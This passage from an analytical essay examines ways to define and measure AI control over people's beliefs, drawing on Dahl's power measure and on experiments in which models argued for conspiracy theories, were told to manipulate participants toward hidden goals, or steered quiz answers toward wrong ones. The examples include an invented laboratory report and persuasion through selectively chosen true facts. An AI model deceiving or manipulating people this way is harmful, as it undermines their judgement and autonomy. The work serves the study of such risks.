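However, giving people a briefing does not make them informed. In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues studied Americans who were confident in mistaken beliefs about welfare, and found that these beliefs made it harder to teach them the correct facts.

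The verdict on an AI can depend on how many participants took in the briefing. In the invented experiment, the briefing raised support from 50% to 58%. If only half the readers took it in and the rest did not change, it raised support by 16 points among those who did. If everyone else would have responded the same way, the informed baseline is 66%. The AI arguing for the proposal brought support to 60%, which would then be 6 points short of informed opinion instead of 2 points beyond it. Researchers therefore need to test what participants learned from the briefing as well as what they now support.

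### Comparing chatbots with deliberation

Hewitt and colleagues used past deliberative polls as a standard for judging chatbots. They took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Three were from the *America in One Room* series and covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting. The fourth, which supplied 36 of the proposals, was a forum run by Meta on how AI chatbots should behave. Each poll had between 393 and 962 participants.

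The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six popular language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters were to discuss their topic with the model. The other quarter, the comparison group, talked with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

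*DeliberationBench* did not instruct its models to persuade. According to its supplement, the only standing instruction to the models that discussed policy was to keep their name and maker secret. The opening message suggested to participants asked the model to be a discussion partner. Conversations averaged about 10 minutes and 6.6 messages from the participant.

About 44% of the people who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views. The average difference between a participant's two ratings, ignoring direction, was 0.94 points on the *America in One Room* proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. Some of this difference must come from people answering inconsistently, but opinions shifted significantly more than in the comparison group. The shifts were modest compared with those in earlier experiments where researchers told models to persuade.

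For the main test, Hewitt and colleagues calculated the average change in opinion on each proposal and compared it with the change in the deliberative poll. Proposals that had gained more support after deliberation also tended to gain more after a conversation with a chatbot. If there were no association, one this strong would occur by chance about 2% of the time for the *America in One Room* proposals and 1% for the chatbot proposals. The association also held within groups defined by party and by initial opinion.

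The comparison group showed no significant association. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the issue caused the pattern. They are probably right, but a direct test of the difference between the groups would be more convincing. An association can be significant in one group and not in another even if the groups don't differ, especially when one group is only a third the size of the other and so has noisier averages.

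They also say that the association suggests the models have "broadly epistemically desirable effects", meaning roughly that they tend to improve people's views. An association is weak evidence for this, because it depends only on whether the two sets of changes rise and fall together. Here are invented changes in support, in percentage points, for two chatbots:

| Proposal | After deliberation | After chatbot P | After chatbot Q |
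|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +16 | +0.8 |
| 2 | +4 | +12 | +0.4 |
| 3 | −2 | +6 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −6 | +2 | −0.6 |

Both chatbots' effects correlate perfectly with those of deliberation. Yet chatbot P always leaves support 8 points higher than deliberation would, and on two proposals it moves people in the opposite direction from deliberation. Chatbot Q barely changes opinion. To test for domination in Zaller's sense, researchers need to measure the distance between opinion after the conversation and opinion after deliberation in comparable samples. The original polls were three to seven years old when the chatbot experiment appeared in print, and public opinion may have changed since they were taken. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and some other issues because the relevant facts had changed too much.

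The results for polarisation suggest that chatbots and deliberation affect opinions differently. In the original deliberative polls, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' mean ratings shrank by an average of 0.31 points per proposal. After the chatbot conversations, it was essentially unchanged (+0.03). Suppose Democrats start at 8 and Republicans at 4, and deliberation brings them to 7 and 5, while a chatbot leaves them unchanged. The overall average is 6 in both cases, but after the chatbot conversation members of both parties are a point away from their informed opinion. The spread of individual opinions grew slightly after the chatbot conversations, but this growth did not differ significantly from that in the comparison group.

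Hewitt and colleagues wonder whether the models told people what they wanted to hear, which opponents in a discussion group seldom do, but their data do not settle this. They also warn that a chatbot may change minds through a different process from deliberation, even when the results match. They do not want developers to train models to do well on their benchmark.

The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants liked some of them much better than others. For ordinary use in 2025, this is mildly reassuring about the worry that one company's model was quietly pulling its users in a different direction from the rest. It does not show how much the same models could change opinions if someone instructed them to promote a particular belief.

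### How much the averages hide

In the invented experiment, the AI arguing for the proposal left support 2 points above the informed baseline, and the AI arguing against it left support 13 points below. With 1,000 people in each condition, chance could easily explain the 2-point gap but not the 13-point gap. But even exact averages would not show how many people hold a belief they would drop if well informed.

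The bounds from the earlier section on what an experiment measures give the possible range for each conversation. After the conversation in favour, 60% support the proposal, and with balanced information 58% would. The share who support it after the conversation but would not if informed is at least 60% − 58% = 2%. It is at most 42%, because only 42% would not support the proposal if informed. After the conversation against, 45% support the proposal and 55% do not. The share who do not support it after this conversation but would if informed is at least 58% − 45% = 13% and at most 55%.

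The AI that looks nearly harmless on average could therefore have left more people with a belief they would drop if they saw the full evidence than the AI that looks harmful did. This would happen if the argument in favour persuaded many people whom the full evidence would have dissuaded, and failed to persuade many whom the full evidence would have convinced. Assuming that everyone moves in the same direction would narrow the range, but that assumption is hard to defend here because a one-sided argument and a balanced briefing may well persuade different people.

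The ranges also include people whom the AI did not affect, such as those who supported the proposal all along but would drop it if informed. Zaller's definition covers only people who would support the proposal after the conversation, but would not support it without the conversation or with balanced information. Given the three averages, their share could be anywhere from 0% to 42%. For the AI arguing against the proposal, the corresponding range is 0% to 50%. Both ranges start at 0% because everyone who departs from informed opinion might have done so without the AI.

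Researchers could learn more by giving participants the briefing after the conversation and seeing who changes their mind. This comes close to testing the definition on individuals, although some people will defend a view they have just adopted, and others will change their answer only because the briefing came last.

### Who decides what good information is?

The result can depend on the choice of briefing. If a different team's briefing had produced 47% support instead of 58%, the AI arguing against the proposal would have been 2 points from the informed baseline, and the AI arguing for it would have been 13 points away. Hewitt and colleagues accept that experts have to select the material for a deliberative poll and that no selection is free of bias. Lukes's critics would add that whoever selects the material has some power over what counts as control.

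One reply is to use several briefings by teams that work independently and differ in their politics. Suppose support for the proposal is 52%, 58% and 61% after three such briefings. Support is 60% with the AI arguing for the proposal, which is within that range, so the researchers should not conclude that this AI led people away from informed opinion. Support is 45% with the AI arguing against it, 7 points below the lowest briefing result. That could match informed opinion only if all three teams were wrong in the same direction.

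This makes the verdict less dependent on any one team, but it requires a larger experiment and misses some cases, because when the range is wide, an AI can mislead people considerably without moving their beliefs outside it. It also works only if the teams do not share the same mistakes. Three briefings on heredity by respected scientists of the 1920s might all have endorsed eugenics. And an AI can sometimes give people better information than the briefing does. Hewitt and colleagues point out that it would be wrong to penalise a model for giving people good information that a deliberative poll had missed, and they recommend investigating large differences case by case.

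### Questions of value

Many of the proposals in *DeliberationBench* depend partly on values. One would give every adult $1,000 a month, and another would let people use chatbots for romantic relationships. Knowing what the grants would cost doesn't determine how much equality is worth. Two well-informed people can disagree, and the same person might take either side depending on which consideration seems more important to her that day. Zaller's definition can allow for disagreement between people, since it depends on what each would think given their own values. It is harder to apply to someone whose values don't settle the matter, because she has no single informed opinion to depart from.

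A persuader may also have changed a person's values. A man who has learned to see his low position as God's will may keep that view after reading any number of reports on wages. By the informed-baseline test, nobody controls his belief, though for Lukes he could be a clear case of power. A stronger definition might cover his case. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, a later book by Althaus, cites Jane Mansbridge's account of interests as the preferences people would have with perfect information, including what they would know after living through the results of each choice. This definition is much harder to measure because no experiment can let the same person live through each choice and compare the results.

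Defenders of the informed baseline can restrict it to factual questions, such as how much a grant would cost or whether a policy reduced emissions elsewhere. Researchers can then compare people's beliefs with the evidence, which mostly removes the worry about imposing values. For a policy proposal, they can ask about the factual claims behind people's support and test those separately. This seems the best use of the definition, although it leaves out a good deal, such as influence that creates no false beliefs. For example, a chatbot can change someone's opinion of a tax by dwelling on one true fact about it for ten minutes.

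### Deceived into a true belief

Suppose a woman's well is contaminated, and she believes this because a chatbot told her so, citing a laboratory report that it made up. A real test would have led her to the same conclusion, so she would keep the belief if well informed, and on this definition nobody controls it. Yet the chatbot lied to her about the report, and she was lucky that its claim about the well was true. Page and Shapiro's indirect method would also give the wrong result here, because relying on false information usually suggests that a person's belief departs from their informed opinion, and hers does not.

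A defender could say that the definition concerns what people end up believing, and that lying is wrong for other reasons. In practice, an evaluation that covers many questions would probably catch the chatbot anyway, because a system that invents evidence for whatever claim it promotes will sometimes promote a false one. Alternatively, the test could cover her reasons as well as her conclusion. If she were well informed, she would know the report did not exist and would stop relying on it, though she would still avoid the water.

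Conversely, a departure from informed belief may not involve control. A doctor who honestly passes on an outdated theory may leave patients with a belief they would drop if well informed. Lukes could call this power, since he does not require intention, but "control" seems a strange word when the doctor shares the mistake and cannot make patients believe whatever he likes. The chatbot may have that ability, if the woman would have been just as convinced by an invented report that her water was safe.

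## Control as the power to produce a chosen belief

On the second definition, a persuader controls people's beliefs to the extent that it can produce whichever belief it chooses, even in people who resist. A driver controls a car in this sense because it goes left when she steers left and right when she steers right. If the wheel turned only to the left, the car would still respond to her, but few people would say she controlled where it went. The doctor with the outdated theory is in a similar position.

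This definition avoids some problems with informed baselines, since nobody has to choose a briefing or decide what well-informed people would think. It also fits a common worry about persuasive AI, which is mainly about who gets to choose what people believe. A company that could steer millions of people towards any opinion it liked would be alarming even if it promoted only sensible ones.

### Dahl's measure of power

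Political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) proposes that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A man on an American street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right will see them all do so, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who sends traffic off its usual route does have power over the drivers, who would otherwise have gone straight on.

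Dahl measures the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

M = p1 − p2.

Here p1 is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p2 is the probability that B does so if A does not act. In Dahl's example, a student, Jones, has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1%, M is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99%, M is 0.98.

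Dahl wrote about what people do, but his formula also applies to what they believe. Suppose each participant in an experiment has one probability of supporting a proposal after a conversation with an AI and another without the conversation. The first probability minus the second is that person's M. By the same algebra as for individual effects, the average M is the average effect that a randomised experiment estimates. In the invented experiment, the average M is 0.10 for the AI that argued in favour.

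M therefore measures influence. Dahl uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably in this paper, though he accepts that the differences matter for other purposes. He notes that M does not depend on what A intends. In his example, whenever a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, the boy goes swimming, when he would otherwise have stayed at home. M is then negative, and Dahl calls this negative power. The father certainly influences his son, but he does not seem to control him, because he always gets the opposite of what he asked for.

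M comes closest to measuring control at its maximum of 1, when B always responds if A acts and never responds otherwise. A can then get either outcome by choosing whether to act. At lower values, M doesn't show what would have happened if A had wanted the opposite outcome. The invented experiment tests this in the conversation against the proposal, but neither p1 nor p2 includes that conversation's results.

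### What control needs besides influence

*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker, 1964) compares Dahl's measure with four others, including one by the sociologist Georg Karlsson that is closer to control. Karlsson defines one person's power over another as the difference between the largest and smallest rewards that the first can cause the second to receive. For beliefs, the equivalent is the difference between the most and least support for a claim that a persuader can produce. Measuring this requires two opposed target beliefs, while Dahl's measure compares a single target belief with inaction.

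A controller must also succeed reliably. Logics of agency, which philosophers and computer scientists use to reason about what agents bring about, make this requirement very strict. They treat the future as a set of possible histories branching from the present. Roughly, an agent sees to it that something happens if it happens in every history still possible after the agent chooses. A stricter version also requires that, before the choice, it might not have happened. Making something more likely is not enough under either version.

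*Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of logic to persuasion. In its example, a bot sells a drug to John, who has back pain, by telling him that it is not addictive, which the bot knows is false. John's wife Ann finds out that the pills are dangerous and takes them out of the closet. Her action guarantees that John does not take the drug, because he no longer has any. The bot's message does not guarantee a sale, because another man with the same pain might have read it and not bought the drug.

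Defining control as reliable success seems more useful than requiring a guarantee, because probably no persuader could ever guarantee what someone will believe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in general as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. An evaluator who adopts this standard can choose a level of reliability in advance, for example by requiring the persuader to produce the chosen belief in at least 90% of people, whichever belief it is.

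In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with things like thermostats and autopilots, a state is reachable if some series of inputs would take the system there from its present state. For someone who mildly doubts a proposal, mild support might be reachable through conversation with a chatbot, but not certainty, however long they talked.

Even when a belief is reachable, the persuader has to find the arguments that lead to it, and feedback helps. Chin and colleagues describe a control loop in which a system senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and repeats these steps until it reaches its goal. The system also needs what they call requisite variety, which is enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way. Suppose that half of a town responds only to statistics and the other half only to personal stories. A leaflet with room for one argument can win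 over at most half the town. A persuader who has both arguments, notices when the first one fails and switches to the other could win over everyone.

Louis Rosenberg, an engineer who works on virtual reality and AI, expects conversational AI to exert this kind of control. His *The Manipulation Problem* (2023) warns of AI agents that pursue "targeted influence objectives" in live conversations with people who do not realise it. XR Guild's *Conversational Agents* describes the problem as a four-step feedback loop around the user, which begins with influence aimed at that individual. According to Imagining the Digital Future's *AIs Are Not Jobsian Bicycles of the Mind*, tools take in what a person does and amplify it, whereas a wearable AI that observes the wearer's reactions and whispers advice forms "a feedback control loop around the human user". In *Worried About AI*, Rosenberg calls on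 regulators to ban AI systems from using people's real-time reactions to persuade them.

A feedback loop can exist without giving much control. A thermostat connected to a weak boiler can measure the temperature, register that the room is too cold and turn on the heat, but the room stays cold. Experiments are needed to find out whether conversational AI has a similarly weak effect on beliefs. Chatbot experiments already include some feedback, because the model reads each reply before it writes its next message. To measure how much the feedback adds, researchers would need a comparison condition in which the AI cannot react to what the person says.

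### Steering range and steerable share

The steering range is the share of people who hold a belief when the persuader pushes them towards it, minus the share who hold it when the persuader pushes them away. In the invented experiment, it is 60% − 45% = 15 percentage points. The 50% support without a conversation isn't needed to calculate the range, but it shows that the conversation in favour raised support by 10 points and the conversation against lowered it by 5.

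The steerable share is the share of people who would end up with whichever of two opposed beliefs the persuader chose. In the example, these are the people who would support the proposal after the conversation arguing for it but not after the one arguing against it. They make up between 15% and 55% of people, according to the bounds that apply to any two conditions.

The steerable share is exactly 15% if nobody moves the wrong way. This is the monotonicity assumption again: nobody would support the proposal after hearing the case against it but not after hearing the case for it. Contrarians, who would end up disagreeing with the AI whichever side it took, break the assumption. If they make up 5% of people, the steerable share must be 20% to produce the same 15-point range.

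Riker notes of negative power that if A knows B will do the opposite of what A says, A can get its way by asking for the reverse. An AI that could recognise contrarians could likewise steer them by arguing against the belief it wanted them to hold. In the most extreme case the figures allow, 55% of people follow the AI and 40% defy it. An AI that could tell the two groups apart could then steer 95% of the population, despite a steering range of only 15 points. This case is far-fetched, but a milder version is possible if an AI can learn from someone's replies how she reacts to being told things.

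The gap between the two measures shrinks as persuaders become more powerful. If support were 95% after the conversation in favour and 5% after the one against, the steering range would be 90 points and the steerable share would be between 90% and 95%. Researchers could therefore recognise near-total control from averages alone, but the results of weaker persuaders are harder to interpret.

Both measures also depend on what counts as the opposite belief, since someone who does not support a proposal may oppose it or have no opinion. Suppose that after the conversation against the proposal, 45% support it, 35% oppose it and 20% are undecided. If only people who would move from support to opposition count as steerable, their share could be zero and is at most 35%.

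### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could raise and lower belief in conspiracy theories, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a conversation with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and afterwards asked them to rate their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

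These are the average changes in belief, in points on the scale. The last column adds the two changes to give a steering range.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | Steering range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.55 | −10.98 | 15.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.3 |
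| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 41.4 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 39.4 |

None of the experiments included a group that had no persuasive conversation, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in such groups. The steering range can be measured without one, since anything else that changed people's ratings should have affected both groups equally. The three newer models had a much wider steering range than GPT-4o, but they talked with a different sample of participants.

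A range of 25 points is a lot of influence for one conversation, but it is far from reliable control. With the safeguards removed, GPT-4o moved 7% of participants by 40 points or more when it argued for a theory, and 16% when it argued against one. At most about 7% of people would therefore have moved that far in whichever direction the researchers chose. The participants had all picked a theory they were unsure about, and committed believers or sceptics would probably have been harder to move. Across the four experiments, the estimated swing between the two conversations was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more tended to move further in both directions.

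When Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it remained about as effective against conspiracy theories, but its effect when promoting them fell by roughly two-thirds. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not try to, and these conversations reduced belief by 14.4 points on average. When it did try, it still had 64% of the effect it had without the instruction. It could do this without many false claims by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

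GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, mostly refused to promote the theories. When instructed to promote them, it tried to in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve that goal, and say that the goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. GPT-5.2 mostly did not pursue the goal in its instructions, so the researchers could not use it to raise belief in conspiracy theories, at least with those prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would have been persuasive if it had tried, or what its developer could have trained it to do.

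After the experiments, participants who had heard the case for a theory had a second conversation with a model, in which they learned that the first had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Among those who had talked with the version of GPT-4o without safeguards, average belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant was unsure whether the government was spraying chemtrails to control behaviour. That person's belief rose from 49 to 99 after talking with standard GPT-4o and fell to 10 after the correction.

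The corrections show that the first AI's effect on people's beliefs was easy to reverse, at least for a second AI minutes later. But they also show people's ratings rising and then falling within a single session, as a steerable person's would. A standard experiment cannot observe this because each person is in only one condition. The corrections are not a clean test of steerability, though, since people might lower their ratings simply because they have learned that somebody lied to them.

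The models had less power over what people would say in public. Dahl calls the set of responses that someone can produce the scope of their power. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After conversations that argued against the theories, the share who would post in support of them fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to argue for the theories, this share rose by only 8.8 points, which was not quite statistically significant, even though Claude raised private belief more when arguing for the theories than it lowered belief when arguing against them.

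### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people ten two-choice quiz questions and rewarded them for right answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or a person offered money to succeed. For each question, the researchers chose at random whether the persuader should push towards the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

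| Share of right answers | Pushed to the right answer | Alone | Pushed to the wrong answer | Steering range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 70.2% | 55.1% | 27.3 points |
| Human persuaders | 78.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% | 15.6 points |

This design suits the definition well because a random draw sets the target and participants must choose one of two answers, so they can't respond as undecided. By the same bounds as before, 27% to 45% of answers would have followed Claude in either direction, compared with 16% to 38% for the human persuaders. A second experiment with DeepSeek v3, using partly different questions, found a range of 25.8 points.

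Claude did not control the answers reliably, since more than half were still right when it argued for the wrong one. At the first question of the quiz, its success rate at persuasion was about 13 percentage points higher than that of the human persuaders, but it then fell by about one point per question, while theirs stayed roughly level. Claude's decline was significant only when it was arguing for wrong answers.

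Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to distrust Claude. After a quiz taker had remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, Claude's success rate was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Some of that gap may exist because stubborn people resist throughout, but the human persuaders' success rate showed almost no such gap. In Rosenberg's feedback loop, the AI learns what works on a person, but the person is also learning how far to trust the AI. To keep producing false beliefs, a controller has to keep people from noticing that the claims are false, and in a general knowledge quiz people often can notice.

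### A controller who never needs to act

Suppose a man believes that a vaccine is safe because his doctor told him it is. The company that runs the assistant on his phone also wants him to believe this, and has instructed the assistant to persuade him if he starts to doubt it. He never does, so the assistant never mentions the subject. If researchers compared him with someone who had the same doctor but no assistant, they would find no difference in belief, so Dahl's M would be zero.

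Riker describes power as potential cause, which means that someone can have power without exercising it. The company may well have the power to produce the belief, even though the doctor produced it. It therefore seems best to say that the company can control what the man believes about the vaccine but did not cause his belief. Someone worried about the man's freedom will object to the company's ability, but we need to ask about the doctor to learn whether the man has good reasons for his belief.

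According to the logic of agency, if the assistant could have made him doubt the vaccine, and its silence guaranteed that he would not, then by keeping quiet it saw to it that he believed the vaccine was safe. This seems too broad, because anyone who could mislead a friend but does not would count as having brought about the friend's beliefs.

Researchers can detect a controller of this kind by giving it a different target. If the assistant could also have persuaded the man that the vaccine was dangerous, its steering range is wide, even though the assistant has no effect in ordinary use. So a wide steering range in an experiment does not show that anybody is controlling people's beliefs outside the experiment.

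### When another source would have done the same

According to *Power and Luck* (2012), the political theorist Brian Barry defined power as the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction one desires. Getting a desired outcome that would have happened anyway is luck. If a chatbot persuades a man of something he would have believed anyway once his neighbour told him, its success is therefore luck and doesn't show power.

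It is harder to apply this when two sources are each enough to produce the belief. Here are invented results for two chatbots, A and B, and a single claim:

| Share who believe the claim | B is silent | B argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| A is silent | 20% | 80% |
| A argues for it | 80% | 80% |
| A argues against it | 10% | 70% |

When both chatbots argue for the claim, removing either one makes no difference, but it would be odd to conclude that neither influences anyone, since together they raise belief by 60 points. Riker discusses a measure of voting power, devised by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, that suggests a way to divide the credit. It considers every order in which the members of a committee could vote one at a time, and counts how often each member casts the deciding vote. With two chatbots, the first adds 60 points and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the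 two possible orders, so each gets credit for 30 points.

To find out who has control, researchers have to change A's target while B carries on as before, because dividing the credit for influence does not settle the question. A has a steering range of 70 points when B is silent, but only 10 points when B argues for the claim. A's control therefore depends largely on B's silence. This fits the condition that a controller's goal must not be a foregone conclusion, since when B argues for the claim, most people will believe it whatever A does. A chatbot tested in isolation could have a much narrower steering range among people who also hear from others.

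### A persuader who can produce only true beliefs

A geometry teacher can persuade nearly all her pupils that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. If she tried to persuade them that the total was 200, they could measure a few triangles and find that she was wrong. She has great influence, but she cannot choose which total they believe, so on this definition she does not control the belief. That conclusion seems right, and we could not reach it by measuring only how many pupils she persuades that the total is 180.

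The steering range can overstate the teacher's control in this case. Suppose that 95% of the pupils believe the total is 180 after she teaches it, but only 30% do after she argues for 200, because most of the others are confused. The steering range is then 65 points, even if no pupil believes the total is 200. The steerable share is correctly zero if it counts only pupils who would believe whichever total she chose. Researchers therefore need to ask both whether people still hold the original belief and what they believe instead.

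Being unable to produce false beliefs is different from choosing not to. The engineers who inspected the bridge have power over the man's belief even if they would never lie, because he would have believed whatever they told him about it. GPT-5.2 may have similar power, since its refusal to promote conspiracy theories does not show that it would be bad at promoting them.

Even a persuader that can produce only true beliefs can usually choose which truths to mention. An AI could steer votes towards either candidate without saying anything false, by telling voters only about the other candidate's failures. Its steering range would be narrow for questions of fact but could still be wide for opinions. The accurate version of GPT-4o also led some people towards false conclusions through the facts it selected.

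### All the other targets

Experiments on conspiracy theories, quiz answers and two-candidate elections give the persuader only two target beliefs, but a single question can have many more. If someone is deciding how high a tax should be, an AI may be able to push her figure up or down but not to bring it to exactly 23%.

The number of possible targets doubles with each added yes-or-no claim, so ten claims allow 1,024 combinations of beliefs. If an AI argues for all ten with one group and against all ten with another, the experiment tests only two of these combinations. The AI may be unable to produce some of the others because beliefs constrain one another. For instance, it would be hard to persuade someone both that a tax did no harm and that it ruined her town.

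Results from one topic are a poor guide to another. Costello and colleagues found an average swing of 38.7 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, but only 18.3 points for a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base. Participants had chosen these theories because they were unsure about them. A swing of either size would be unlikely for a belief people are sure of, such as which country they live in.

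Dahl doubted that power over different things could be measured on a single scale. He could get ten students to turn up for an exam when they would rather have left town, and the local police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought any judgment about whether he or the police had more power would be arbitrary. Similarly, a steering range of 25 points means little unless researchers also report which people, beliefs and pair of targets it covers.

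## Control as the bypassing of judgement

On the third definition, controlling a person's belief means producing it by bypassing or weakening their judgement. Suppose two chatbots can each move support for a new tram line by 25 points, depending on which side they argue. The first uses passenger forecasts, costs and the best arguments for its side. The second makes up an accident report, or hints to a voter that her neighbours will think less of her if she disagrees. Only the second chatbot controls what voters believe on this definition, even though both have the same steering range.

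The argument for this definition is that people who change their minds for good reasons are still in charge of their own beliefs, however much those beliefs change. The geometry teacher convinces nearly all her pupils, but they have no grounds for complaint because they can check what she tells them. A pensioner whom a con man fools into trusting a worthless bond has a serious complaint, even if the con man fools only one pensioner in fifty and so has an average effect of just 2 percentage points.

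The definition also explains what was wrong when a chatbot used an invented laboratory report to convince a woman that her well was contaminated. The belief was true, but the chatbot gave her no real evidence to judge.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. AI-generated text is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways that damage people's ability to decide for themselves. Both definitions concern likely effects, so a message can be manipulative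 even if it influences nobody.

El-Sayed and colleagues, following the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, distinguish two ways manipulation can work. It can bypass reason by influencing people without their noticing, or it can counter reason by stirring feelings that they do notice. For example, a salesman may counter a man's reason by making him ashamed of his old watch, so that he buys a new one he knows he can't afford.

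El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Rational persuasion can have a bad outcome, as when someone uses good arguments to persuade a parent to cook a nutritious meal and neither knows that the child is allergic to it. Manipulation harms a person's autonomy even if the outcome is good, although other considerations can sometimes outweigh that harm. They focus on the process partly because outcomes are hard to foresee. For example, advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is underweight.

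Gabriel and colleagues think manipulation can be unintentional. A fitness assistant trained to maximise engagement might omit the risks of too much exercise, because users who know the risks exercise less. They also doubt that giving someone a false reason counts as rational persuasion. If someone says "let's go to the beach, the weather is nice" when it is raining, the listener does reason, but from something that only looks like a reason. The con man's pensioner may also have thought carefully about the bond, so the definition has to cover interference with the information people reason from as well as with their reasoning.

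Relying on other people is harder to classify. The man who believes the engineers about his bridge uses a mental shortcut by trusting qualified people on technical matters. If every use of a shortcut were manipulation, hardly anyone could learn from an expert without being manipulated. The engineers don't exploit his shortcut, because they are qualified and have inspected the bridge. A chatbot that falsely claimed to be an engineer would exploit it, even if it said the same words about the bridge.

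### The Google DeepMind experiments

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, based a set of experiments at Google DeepMind on this distinction. They measured propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how much people change as a result of talking with it. They tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and ran separate experiments on public policy, personal finance and health in each country.

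About a third of participants went into each of three conditions at random:

- Told to manipulate: the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to oppose a policy, and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative tactics.
- Not told to manipulate: the model had a hidden goal, but its instructions did not mention those tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
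- Information cards: participants did not talk with an AI. They turned over cards on a screen and read short arguments.

The cards were also one-sided. In the finance experiments, for instance, a participant saw three favourable comments on one fund and three unfavourable comments on the other. The results therefore show how much more people changed after a conversation with a one-sided AI than after reading one-sided cards. The AI's effect compared with no persuasion may be quite different.

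Participants gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation or the cards. In public policy, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that worked within 20 minutes for most users but left 30% of them groggy the next morning, and a slower one with few side effects. The finance and health ratings are closer to preferences than to beliefs, though they presumably rest on beliefs about what the funds or supplements would do.

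If participants started on the opposite side from the persuader, the researchers recorded whether they crossed the midpoint of the scale, which they called a flip. These are the shares who did, calculated from the study's counts:

| Share whose view flipped | Cards | AI not told to manipulate | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
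| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The other participants started at the midpoint or on the persuader's side. The researchers recorded whether these participants' views became much stronger, defined as moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

Participants then had chances to act. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a further bonus on their chosen investment. In health, they could ask to see a health adviser and exchange some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants learned this only at the end.

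Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. In the finance experiments, 327 people flipped after talking with the AI that had instructions to manipulate and 175 did not, so the odds of a flip were 1.869. After the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.543. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44, where 1 would mean no difference between the AI and the cards. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio makes the difference look larger than the percentages do. Here 65% of people flipped after talking with the AI and 35% after the cards, which is less than double.

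The first number in each cell is for the AI told to manipulate, and the second is for the AI not told to. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Odds ratio compared with cards | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| View flipped | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
| View became much stronger | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
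| Signed petition or asked for adviser | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
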